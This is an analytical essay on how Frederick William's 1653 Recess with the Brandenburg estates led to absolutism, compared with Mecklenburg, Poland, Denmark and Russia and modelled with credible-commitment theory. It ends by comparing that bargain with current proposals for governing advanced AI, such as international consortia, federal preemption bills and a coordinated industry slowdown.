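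Good evidence supports the political argument. In 1653 Frederick William insisted on his right to appoint outsiders, and four years later he sent the Calvinist Bogusław Radziwiłł to govern Lutheran Prussia. Mitchell, drawing on Gorski, also finds very little cooperation between the ruler and the nobles during Frederick William's reign. The Elector and his successors were often reluctant even to lend their soldiers to landlords with rebellious villagers. The political argument explains this lack of cooperation, which the compromise thesis cannot do because it treats the ruler and the nobles as allies.

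The argument about belief is weaker. John Sigismund and his son George William were both Calvinists, but neither built a strong state in the 27 years between the conversion and 1640, and Baumgart sees little sign in that period of the new statecraft Hintze described. Calvinist princes in Anhalt and the Palatinate did not create anything like the Prussian monarchy. In Cleves, Calvinist nobles and townsmen were among Frederick William's opponents. His servants were not always disciplined either, since his own valet took more money from the King of France than from him. Calvinism helps explain where Frederick William found officials who did not depend on the estates, but not how he paid for his army.

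### How absolute was the monarchy?

Baumgart doubts that the monarchy was as absolute as most of these explanations assume. In Heinrich's collection he writes that Frederick William never set out to suppress the estates altogether and did not abolish them in any of his lands. Frederick William placed his own officials beside the old institutions, and they gradually took over so much work that the estates could no longer endanger his central policies. Even in the army, private military contractors still had a part when he died in 1688, and he had not fully established his authority as commander-in-chief.

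A theory of Prussian absolutism therefore has to explain only how a prince could collect a tax after his estates had refused it, not how he could abolish the estates.

Baumgart also keeps part of the compromise thesis. He thinks the concessions of 1653 strengthened the nobles' already very independent position in the countryside over the long run, and that the towns lost economic strength and political influence. This is compatible with Hagen's evidence that rents fell and wages rose for half a century after the Recess, because a lord could keep his court and his authority over a village even as his income from it fell.

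### Mecklenburg and Poland, where the nobles won

Mecklenburg is the closest comparison, because it bordered Brandenburg and had the same kind of economy. Its nobles farmed large estates with villagers' labour and sold grain abroad. The Thirty Years' War devastated the country and left landlords short of workers. They had more legal power over villagers than landlords in most of Brandenburg. An ordinance of 1654, one year after the Recess, treated villagers as serfs who could not marry without their lord's permission. In the following century the lords drove many farmers off the land.

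Duke Karl Leopold of Mecklenburg, who succeeded in 1713, also tried to become an absolute ruler. He wanted a larger army and taxes that the nobles had not approved. He married a niece of Tsar Peter I of Russia and brought Russian troops into the country. The nobles appealed to the Emperor, who ordered Hanover and Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel to intervene. Their soldiers occupied the duchy in 1719, and in 1728 the Emperor's court suspended Karl Leopold from government. In 1755 his successor signed a settlement guaranteeing the estates' rights, which remained the basis of Mecklenburg's constitution until 1918.

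Duke Karl Leopold of Mecklenburg could rely on the same imperial recess of 1654 that obliged Brandenburg's subjects to pay for fortresses and garrisons. He was ambitious, and his nobles had as much power over villagers as they could have wanted. But he had no second territory to draw on if the first refused him. He also lacked the protection that rank gave Frederick William, because a duke of Mecklenburg had no vote in imperial elections. The Emperor had wanted the Elector of Brandenburg's vote and soldiers in the 1650s, so he had good reason not to punish him for overriding his estates.

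The nobles of Poland-Lithuania went further. During the sixteenth century they restricted villagers' right to leave, made weekly labour compulsory and stopped the king's courts from hearing cases between private lords and their villagers. They also controlled the state. From 1505 the king could not make new laws without parliament's consent, from 1573 the nobles elected him, and after 1652 a single deputy could break up a parliamentary session by objecting.

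War did not change this balance, although Poland was in greater danger than Brandenburg. Russian and Swedish armies overran much of Poland in the 1650s. After the Northern War, which gave Frederick William his permanent army, King John Casimir tried to strengthen the Polish crown by having his successor chosen during his lifetime. Part of the nobility rebelled in 1665 and defeated the royal army the next year, and he abdicated in 1668. Poland kept regular troops, but parliament controlled their funding, and in 1717 it fixed the army at 24,000 men for a country many times the size of Brandenburg. Russia, Austria and Prussia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795. Macmillan therefore contrasts Poland, a huge constitutional state that failed, with Brandenburg, a small one that moved towards absolutism and succeeded.

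*Two ages of seigneurial economy in Brandenburg-Prussia* suggests that Brandenburg's nobles, left to themselves, might have followed the model of Mecklenburg or Poland. Landlords who lived by exporting grain did not need an absolute monarch to keep their villagers at work. This is hard to reconcile with Vogler and Vetter's view that the nobles needed an absolutist state to defend their position, because nobles with the same interests in Mecklenburg and Poland defended theirs more thoroughly without one.

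### Denmark, where the king turned on the nobles

Denmark became an absolute monarchy in 1660 by a different route. Until then its king was elected, and each new ruler had to sign a charter that guaranteed the power of a noble council. The nobles were largely exempt from tax. Between 1657 and 1660 Sweden defeated Denmark, took its provinces east of the Sound and besieged Copenhagen, whose citizens helped save the city. The war left the crown deep in debt.

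When the Danish estates met in Copenhagen in September 1660, they quarrelled over a tax on consumption, as the Brandenburg estates had a few years earlier. The nobles tried to protect their exemption, while the clergy and townsmen, led by Bishop Hans Svane and the mayor, Hans Nansen, wanted everyone to pay. In October the clergy and townsmen proposed making the crown hereditary, which would end the charters that gave the nobles their hold over the king. Frederick III closed the city gates so that the nobles could not leave and break up the meeting, and they gave way within days. The king then had the estates release him from his charter. In January 1661 he had his subjects sign an act recognising him as absolute ruler, and the Royal Law of 1665 set out his powers.

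The Danish king did not give the nobles new rights over the peasantry in exchange for their consent to absolute rule. On Zealand and the neighbouring islands, custom already tied male villagers to the estate where they were born, and the crown ended this bond in 1702. In 1733 it introduced a new bond for the whole country, which tied men of working age to their estates so that landlords could supply recruits and keep their workers. The monarchy had by then been absolute for more than seventy years, so this help to landlords cannot have caused the change of government.

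Frederick William would have found it harder to do the same in 1653. The war had emptied Brandenburg's provincial towns, and Berlin's citizens, unlike Copenhagen's, had not recently defended their country. Ordinary burghers supported his urban excise and helped him tax the towns, but he never tried to mobilise them against the landed nobility.

### Russia, where autocracy came first

Russia fits the idea of a bargain better than Denmark does. After riots in Moscow in 1648, Tsar Alexis called an assembly that approved a new law code in 1649. Lords had previously had a limited number of years to reclaim a runaway peasant. The code removed the limit, as the provincial gentry had been demanding, and bound the peasant's family too. The Brandenburg Recess had a milder rule of this kind, but it applied only in districts of strict serfdom, while the Russian rule covered the whole country.

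The Russian gentry had much less to bargain with than the Brandenburg nobles. Many of them held land on condition that they fought for the tsar, and no assembly had an established right to refuse him taxes. The tsar needed them as cavalrymen, and they could not equip themselves for war if their peasants left for richer estates. The code therefore helped the gentry perform a service they already owed. It may have made them more loyal, but they had no comparable political rights to give up in return.

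Russian nobles' obligation to serve lasted longer than in any comparable deal in the West. Peter I made service stricter after 1700 and built a permanent army from peasant conscripts. In 1762 Peter III released the nobles from compulsory service, but they kept their serfs until 1861 without owing service in return.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

The table sets the five cases side by side.

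| State | Power over peasants | External threat | Standing army | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg | subjection in most districts, strict serfdom in a few; confirmed in 1653 | high | permanent after 1660; about 30,000 men by 1688, in all the Elector's lands | ruler taxed without consent; estates survived with less power |
| Mecklenburg | general serfdom, set out in law in 1654 | high | small; the duke failed to enlarge it | nobles defeated the duke and kept their constitution |
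| Poland-Lithuania | serfdom, with no appeal to the king's courts from private estates | very high | small for the country's size; parliament controlled its pay | nobles contained the king; neighbours divided the country |
| Denmark | villagers tied to estates in the islands; a national bond only in 1733 | very high | permanent after 1660 | king became absolute against the nobles, with commoners' support |
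| Russia | serfdom without a time limit on recovery from 1649 | high | noble cavalry and paid regiments; a permanent conscript army under Peter I | autocracy existed already and grew stronger |

Lords' power over their peasants was not enough to produce absolutism. Lords in Mecklenburg and Poland had more of this power than those in most of Brandenburg, and they used their strength to resist their rulers. A landlord secure on his estate may be content to leave government to others, but he also has the income and local authority to oppose the ruler.

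Confirming this power does not seem to have been necessary for absolutism in general either, since the Danish king became absolute by joining the commoners against the nobles. But Frederick William's towns were much weaker than Denmark's, so he may still have needed the nobles' goodwill. If he had refused to confirm their rights in 1653, he would probably have lost the grant, though within a few years he was collecting far more without their agreement.

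The Elector also gave up little by confirming the nobles' privileges, since he was a great landlord himself and already wanted to preserve the estate system. Hagen counts the restoration of noble and crown estates worked by subject villagers among the main aims of early absolutism in Brandenburg. Attacking this system would have united the nobles against the Elector and damaged his own revenues, and there is no sign that he considered it.

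The evidence best supports the view that confirming the nobles' lordship helped the Elector. It brought in money when he had little, and it gave the nobles something to lose in an open conflict. It may also be one reason why they only protested against his taxes after 1660, rather than taking up arms as Polish nobles did against John Casimir. They also held back because they were poor after the war, had no foreign protector, and faced a ruler who had the soldiers. The surviving evidence does not show how much each reason mattered.

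The comparison does not single out another cause in place of the bargain, but the nobles' ability to stop a prince from raising troops seems to have mattered most. The Polish nobles could do this through parliament and by rebellion, and those of Mecklenburg could call on the Emperor. In Brandenburg the estates could refuse the Elector money, but he could turn to his other territories and foreign allies. All five states faced serious external threats, so danger alone cannot explain why their governments developed so differently. Standing armies match the outcomes better, but a prince's ability to keep an army without consent is part of what absolutism means, so it needs explaining too.

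One clear exception among the five cases is enough to disprove a universal rule. But comparing them cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the states also differed in size, religion, the strength of their towns and how they chose their rulers. The cases are not independent either. Sweden's wars of the 1650s struck Poland, Denmark and Brandenburg almost at once, and Frederick William's gains in Prussia were losses for Poland.

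A larger sample reduces some of these difficulties. Karaman and Pamuk found that, under the pressure of war, representative governments raised more revenue in urban, commercial countries, while authoritarian governments raised more in rural ones. Brandenburg, with its ruined towns and large estates, belongs with the rural countries. But their study measures tax revenue and does not test whether princes won their nobles' consent by giving them power over villagers. To test that, historians would need to know how much power lords actually had in each country. Law codes are a poor guide to this, and Brandenburg's labour statute of 1683, for example, was widely ignored.

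## Why was one promise broken and the other largely kept?

In the Recess of 1653, Frederick William promised to consult the estates and confirmed the lords' courts. He soon ignored the first promise, but the courts lasted until the middle of the nineteenth century. He had made both promises to the same people, so his honesty alone cannot explain why he treated the two differently.

Economists and political scientists call this a problem of credible commitment. A promise is credible if the person who makes it will still have a reason to keep it when doing so becomes inconvenient. Subjects can sue each other over a broken contract, but a dictator and his allies have no independent authority to enforce their agreements, as Svolik points out in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). The Brandenburg estates were nearly in this position, because the Emperor, though legally above the Elector,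 had good reason not to punish him.

### Why kings repaid their loans, and why they stopped

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain the problem using a loan to a king. Once the king has the money, his main reason to repay it is that he will want to borrow again. Medieval kings mostly did repay, but some turned on their lenders when they found a more plentiful source of money. Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating in England on a larger scale. War also weakened the incentive to repay, because a king who might lose his throne this year cared little about his credit in ten years' time.

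A ruler can try to win trust by behaving consistently or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking his word. North and Weingast found that the first method very seldom worked, because rulers who were short of money eventually broke their promises. James I of England, for example, offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. A bargain with a ruler therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have a reason to keep it once it is made.

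After 1655, Frederick William was tempted to break his word both because he was at war and because he could use his soldiers to raise money without relying on the estates' goodwill.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that a ruler can make a one-time gain, *g*, by breaking a promise. If he does, his supporters may withdraw their help for good, which would cost him *c* every year from the next year on. The chance that they do so together is *p*. The ruler also cares less about next year than about this one, so he multiplies next year's loss by δ, a number between 0 and 1. He multiplies the following year's loss by δ², and so on. Added up over all future years, a yearly loss of *c* counts as *c* times δ/(1−δ). He keeps the promise if

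*g* ≤ *p* · *c* · δ/(1−δ)

If δ is 0.9, then δ/(1−δ) is 9, so a yearly loss of 1 weighs as much as a single loss of 9 today. The numbers in the table are invented and use a δ of 0.9 and a *p* of 1, where a *p* of 1 means the supporters are certain to act together.

| Promise | Gain from breaking it (*g*) | Yearly loss (*c*) | Total future loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To consult the estates, when they control the tax | 100 | 20 | 180 | kept |
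| To consult the estates, once troops can collect taxes | 100 | 5 | 45 | broken |
| To respect the manorial courts | 30 | 10 | 90 | kept |

In the first two rows, the Elector gains the same amount from ignoring the estates, but he loses much less once he has troops. In 1653, a prince who offended the estates risked losing money that only they could raise. A few years later, he had soldiers and a War Commissariat to raise it. With these numbers, he breaks the promise once the yearly loss drops below about 11.

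The Elector largely kept his promise on the manorial courts because he was himself a great landlord, had less to gain by abolishing them, and could not easily replace the lords who ran them. He could use soldiers to force a village to hand over money, but not to settle its recurring disputes over inheritances and boundaries.

War can also change the result by making the ruler less patient. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a yearly loss of 1 counts as only 4 in total. The future loss from ignoring the estates then falls from 180 to 80, which is less than the gain of 100, even if the Elector still depends on them for money. The loss from abolishing the courts falls from 90 to 40, which is still more than the gain of 30. The Northern War could therefore have led the Elector to break the promise to consult but keep the promise about the courts, even without the new means of collecting taxes.

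The peace of 1660 helps to separate these two causes. When the war ended, the diets refused to continue the tax, and the Elector collected it anyway. If he had ignored the estates only because his survival was at stake, he would probably have gone back to seeking their consent. Their refusal did him little harm, which suggests he depended on them less than before. He may also have remained impatient, since he never stopped believing his lands were in danger.

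### The supporters he needed

A theory about which supporters a ruler needs helps explain why the Elector rewarded the nobles with privileges. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) distinguish the selectorate, which is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward this coalition with private goods, which go only to its members, or with public goods, which benefit everyone.

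They give the example of a leader with $1,000, who could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, each can have $100 in private goods instead, which they will prefer. If the leader needs 100 supporters, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. Leaders who need few supporters therefore tend to hand out favours.

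The theory does not fit Brandenburg exactly, because the Elector inherited his office rather than being chosen by a selectorate. But he still needed the help of a small part of the population to govern. He rewarded these people with posts, tax exemptions and jurisdiction over others. Most of these privileges cost him less than cash would have, because villagers bore much of the expense.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that supporters are more loyal when the leader has many others to choose from. Someone who helps a challenger to power cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If a coalition needs 10 members and 100 people are eligible, the chance of a place is one in ten. A supporter facing those odds will stay with the present leader for a modest reward.

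Although the Elector faced no rival for his throne, a similar logic applied to his officials. In 1653 he had kept the right to appoint well-qualified outsiders, so he could recruit commissars and officers from all his lands and from abroad, and easily replace any who displeased him.

Lords were much harder to replace. In 1710 nobles had jurisdiction over about 1,260 Brandenburg villages, and they did this work without a salary from the Elector. If one salaried judge could have served five villages, the crown would have needed about 250 new judges for Brandenburg alone, equal to half the posts in the whole monarchy's higher civil service. The crown already had officials who ran its own villages, so it could presumably have extended this system, though slowly and at great expense.

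Most states have faced the same difficulty. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) argues that people always live within some basic social structure, so a national ruler has to impose his authority on communities that may already have leaders. In most Brandenburg villages, the leader was the lord.

The two promises also gave the nobles different amounts of power. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state and thus the power to challenge him. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) hold that a ruler does not truly share power unless breaking the arrangement would harm him. Article 14 of the Recess promised the nobles a hearing but gave them no office, money or soldiers to enforce that promise. A lord with a manorial court, by contrast, ran part of the government himself.

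The statistical evidence for the theory of necessary supporters is disputed. *The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, used a large body of data to argue that most of democracy's apparent effects come from the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) replied that the statistical method left out relevant factors and so biased the results. This criticism weakens the claim about democracies in general, but the Elector's difficulty in replacing 1,260 village courts does not depend on that claim.

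### Why supporters need to meet

Supporters can hold a ruler to his promises more easily if they can tell one another how he has treated them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagines an island whose ruler occasionally has to fight off a challenger. His captains fight because he promises to reward them, but after winning he may be tempted to keep the money. If each captain deals with him separately, the others may never find out that one has been cheated, and that captain can withdraw only his own help. But if the captains meet regularly at court, they will notice when one of them has a grievance, and all of them can desert the ruler.

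In Myerson's example, the island yields an income of 90. A ruler whose captains can bring him down can credibly promise to pay 30 of them, at 2.5 each. A ruler who deals with each captain separately cannot recruit anyone once his rivals are expected to have more than about 12 captains. If his captains can meet but can only refuse to fight for him, that limit rises to about 16. A ruler who needs help to win power therefore gains by giving his supporters a way to punish him.

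The Brandenburg diet served some of the same purposes as Myerson's court. Nobles from different districts could learn there what the Elector had done to others, and they could refuse him money together, but they could not remove him. His promise to consult the estates was in effect a promise to keep convening the diet. Once he stopped relying on it, the nobles also found it harder to act together over his other promises, especially after their last assembly in 1683.

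The English Parliament was in a much stronger position by 1688, the year Frederick William died. It had helped to remove two kings, Charles I and James II, and North and Weingast think this made the threat of removal credible to later kings. It alone could approve new taxes, and it soon won the right to check how the crown spent them. Kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders noticed the change, and government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. North and Weingast add that the earlier opposition to the crown would probably have failed if the king had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

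Parliament also gave the crown enough revenue to fight a major war against France, so the king had much less reason to break his word. It had withheld money from the earlier Stuarts to protect its rights, and they had looked for worse ways to raise it. The Brandenburg nobles faced a similar choice when they rejected a general excise. If they had accepted it in return for a share in running it, the Elector might have gained less by acting without them. In the model, consultation would have survived even after the troops arrived if that gain had fallen from 100 to 45 or less. But the Elector might not have accepted shared control, since he disliked any limit on his judgement in an emergency.

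### How far he respected the lords' powers

The Elector kept the promise about local powers less fully than the table suggests. He had never promised the lords the final say, since villagers could still appeal. According to the nobles, frivolous suits also went unpunished, and the rent-free years he decreed for settlers in 1661 applied to private estates despite the nobles' protests.

These cases suggest that the nobles' chance of acting together depended on what the Elector did to them. Abolishing every manorial court would have hurt every lord, but when a village won an appeal, only one lord lost, and his neighbours had little reason to stop cooperating with the Elector. Suppose that a small intrusion gains the Elector 10, a joint reaction would cost him 10 a year, and the chance of one is 0.1. His expected future loss is 9, so he intrudes. He would hold back only if the chance rose above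 one in nine.

The Elector intervened mostly on farms that paid tax, where he had the most to gain. This let him trim the lords' powers without governing their villages himself.

With invented numbers, though, it is easy to make the model fit almost any outcome. For example, the manorial courts ended in 1849, after a revolution. Without separate measures of the gain from abolishing them and the state's ability to replace them, saying that one or the other had increased only restates what happened. The change after 1655 is a better test because the army and the War Commissariat visibly reduced the Elector's dependence on the estates.

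### Beliefs, custom and divided nobles

Myerson himself gives beliefs a larger role than the simple model does. In his account, a captain does what he expects the other captains to do, whether that is supporting the leader or deserting him. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and custom or a shared sense of who belongs in power may determine which one the captains hold. The Elector could then have got away with ignoring the estates mainly because each noble expected the rest to give in.

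Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, doubt that beliefs decide such conflicts when so much is at stake. In their model, each ally has slightly different private information about what he would gain from a rebellion, and joins only if the gain looks large enough. This small uncertainty leaves one predictable outcome instead of two. The balance of power largely determines whether the threat of rebellion is credible. When power shifts strongly towards the ruler, he abandons the councils where he shared it.

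The early 1660s support Boix and Svolik, at least on taxes. The deputies met, found that they agreed and jointly refused to pay. They failed because the Elector could manage without their approval, not because they lacked a common position. Beliefs may still have mattered at the next step, since each noble would have had to decide whether to resist the soldiers and could not count on his neighbours to join him.

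Law and custom are a simpler explanation, but custom alone did not protect a privilege. The estates' right to vote taxes was old, and Frederick William overrode it for decades. The manorial courts were older than the Recess, and he may never have considered abolishing them. He believed that an emergency entitled him to override old rights, which gave him a reason to ignore the estates on taxes and war but not to interfere with who judged farmers' disputes.

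Custom may have helped by making some breaches easier to recognise. Myerson suggests that a ruler will hesitate to break a formal rule if his supporters would see this as cheating one of them. Any lord could imagine losing his own court, but a deputy whose advice the Elector had ignored had suffered a less obvious injury.

In the model, the nobles are also certain to act together, but in practice they often failed to do so even when it was in their interest. They had asked the government to limit wages and then broke the limit to attract each other's ploughmen. If the chance of joint action was only 0.5, the future loss from ignoring the estates would have been 90 instead of 180, even before the Elector had his army. This is less than the gain of 100, so the promise to consult would have been worthless from the start, as Macartney thought the article on war and peace was.

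The promise about the courts would still have held, because the Elector's expected loss from breaking it would have been 45 and his gain only 30. The nobles also needed less organisation to punish him. They had to agree at a diet to refuse a tax, but a lord who lost his court would have stopped doing its work, and the Elector would have had to find new judges even if the nobles had not coordinated.

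### What villagers could do

Villagers bore much of the burden of the settlement and had no say in it. Rulers elsewhere also preferred to put such burdens on people who had little power to retaliate. The Stuart kings of England sold monopolies to raise money, and North and Weingast explain that the best targets were profitable trades whose members were outside the king's constituency.

In Myerson's model, a ruler who cheats one of his supporters risks losing the trust of the others, but he may be able to cheat people they regard as alien without losing anything. The Recess contained rules that favored villagers, but the Elector had made these promises to the estates, and the nobles were unlikely to withdraw their help if he failed to protect a villager from a lord. The rules helped villagers mainly when the Elector had his own reason to enforce them, usually because he wanted tax from their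 farms.

The villagers' numbers did not give them much power either, because they could rarely act together. Hagen reports that when the villagers of the Prignitz sued jointly in 1643, the Elector objected that they did not form a "corporate body". A single village could sue its lord as a community, but the Elector would not accept a whole district's peasants as one party.

Svolik's figures on modern dictatorships suggest that rulers usually have more to fear from regime insiders than from popular uprisings. Of the 303 dictators whose unconstitutional loss of power between 1946 and 2008 he could explain, insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32. Frederick William ruled in a very different period, and nobody came close to overthrowing him, but the comparison helps explain why a ruler might attend to a few hundred nobles before many thousands of villagers.

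Flight deterred lords from demanding more labour more effectively than revolt did, because a family could leave without waiting for anyone else and was therefore more likely to act. Suppose that a lord could gain 10 by making the demand, and that he counts future losses as nine times the yearly loss. A general strike would cost him 20 a year, but if the chance of one is only 1 in 20, his expected loss is 1 a year. He counts this as 9 and makes the demand. If he is instead certain to lose one or two families, at a cost of 2 a year, he counts the loss as 18 and does not make the demand.

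The danger of losing villagers also affected the crown's own estates. In 1652 the Privy Council told the Elector that the tenant of one estate was demanding full pre-war dues, which were "nowhere else given or claimed". Competition for settlers had lowered dues, although no law required it. Villagers had this protection only while labour was scarce.

Lawsuits could protect villagers who stayed, but only while the Elector had an interest in hearing them, and they helped much less when he was taking the money himself. Some villagers petitioned for relief from the contribution after the Thirty Years' War, and the government granted several remissions because a farm whose owner had fled would have yielded no tax.

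## What bargains over the control of AI have been proposed or struck?

The Recess of 1653 was a side-bargain, a deal in which a ruler wins the consent of a powerful group by granting it privileges that largely burden others. In Brandenburg the burden fell mainly on villagers, who had no say in the deal. Governments and AI companies are now arguing over who may build, sell and use the most capable AI systems, and some of their deals have a similar structure. The comparison with Brandenburg is an inference, since the parties themselves draw on nuclear weapons, satellites and American law.

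### The security argument for few controllers

Advanced AI could help its users build weapons or attack other countries' computer systems, so some writers want to limit who can control it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply nuclear strategy to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want states to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from rogue actors, while using AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

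"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against letting one state control advanced AI alone. It predicts that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to dominate the others, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

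A few rival states would therefore hold the most dangerous AI. Each would hold back out of fear, so none would pay the others to consent. Countries too weak to threaten a data centre would have no say, although a failure of deterrence could harm them too. The arrangement has no end date and would last only as long as sabotage stayed easy. It resembles the Elector's relations with Sweden and Poland more than his deal with the estates.

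Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants governments to have more power over AI companies in their own countries. In a June 2026 essay, he worried that official action was at least a year behind the technology. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a passage quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and cars. His argument, like the Elector's appeal to necessity, leaves open who decides how great the danger is.

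Amodei also proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net to compensate people whose work AI disrupts. In a side-bargain, the ruler makes concessions to the group whose consent he needs, and workers like these get nothing.

The *Examiner* article objects that acting on Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competition. A large company can afford to comply with rules that a small one cannot. In an exchange on X, Amodei rejected the idea that a country must either concentrate AI in a few companies through regulation or distribute it widely, calling it "a false choice." He pointed out that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Both sides have a point, because a rule can restrain a large company and still hurt its smaller rivals more. The effect on those rivals depends largely on whether the rule exempts small developers.

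### A shared monopoly

The research organisation Forethought has proposed that several countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

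Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes governing AGI on the model of Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Other writers have usually looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper argues that Intelsat is a better model because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or science.

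Under the plan, a small group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of the most advanced models outside it. Votes would depend on each country's financial stake, and the United States would hold 52 percent. Its partners would pay part of the costs in return for a stake and a vote. The members would divide control over the computing power and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

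With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could win any simple-majority decision even if every partner opposed it. For a two-thirds decision, it would need nearly 15 percentage points more, and partners with 34 percent could block it. The partners' protection would therefore depend on which decisions required more than a simple majority. Their control of computers and model weights might matter as much as their votes. The Brandenburg nobles similarly kept the courts they ran long after the Elector had stopped listening to their diet.

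Of the plans for international control, this one looks most like a side-bargain. The leading country would gain most of the control and give a few partners shares and votes in return, while everyone else lost the freedom to build advanced AI. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that outsiders would also have less leverage over a consortium than over a single government leading the project alone. Other countries might win access to a single government's model by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, but a consortium would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

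Forethought's reasons differ from the Elector's, though. The plan is meant to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence, and it gives non-members incentives to cooperate. The monopoly would be short-term, and the project would, where possible, avoid settling major questions permanently.

Intelsat offers some support for this hope. Its interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States a majority of the votes until a permanent agreement replaced it in 1973. But a country that led in AGI might be able to force its partners to keep the original terms, which the United States could not do with a satellite network.

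The plan also fits badly with the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A rival such as China might see an American-led monopoly as the kind of bid for dominance it should sabotage. The incentives for countries outside the project would have to be large enough to prevent this.

### Federal rules in exchange for state laws

American states have been making their own AI laws. On 4 June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have replaced some of these laws with federal rules. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

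House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The draft had some features of a side-bargain. The federal government would have taken control from the states, and the companies would have got relief from state rules. Much of the harm would have fallen on residents who relied on those rules. But these residents elect members of Congress, whereas Brandenburg's villagers had no seat in the diet. Congress also does not need the companies' consent to regulate them, though their opposition can make a bill harder to pass.

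The freeze had a fixed term, like the grant of 1653. When that grant ran out, the Elector had soldiers who could keep collecting the tax. Congress would have had to pass another law to keep the states from enforcing their AI laws after the freeze ended.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Obernolte said the bill would give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. Its requirements varied with the size of the developer, which partly answers the worry about small companies. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven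 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The offer to limit state laws had disappeared by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

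| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government evaluators inside the companies | limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

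These proposals are ordinary regulation. They would give the executive branch a great deal of control over AI, but they do not secure the companies' agreement by granting them a privilege that disadvantages others. The SAFE AI Act would instead make companies pay for some of the harm their models cause to outsiders.

None of the three is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, so limits on state laws could return in exchange for Republican votes.

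### Permission to slow down together

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. This is a problem for AI companies that think they should all slow down, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

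On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government did not need to take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

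Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, so subscribers get less for their money, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their lead lawyer also said that AI could "kill us all" if for-profit companies controlled safety through private agreements.

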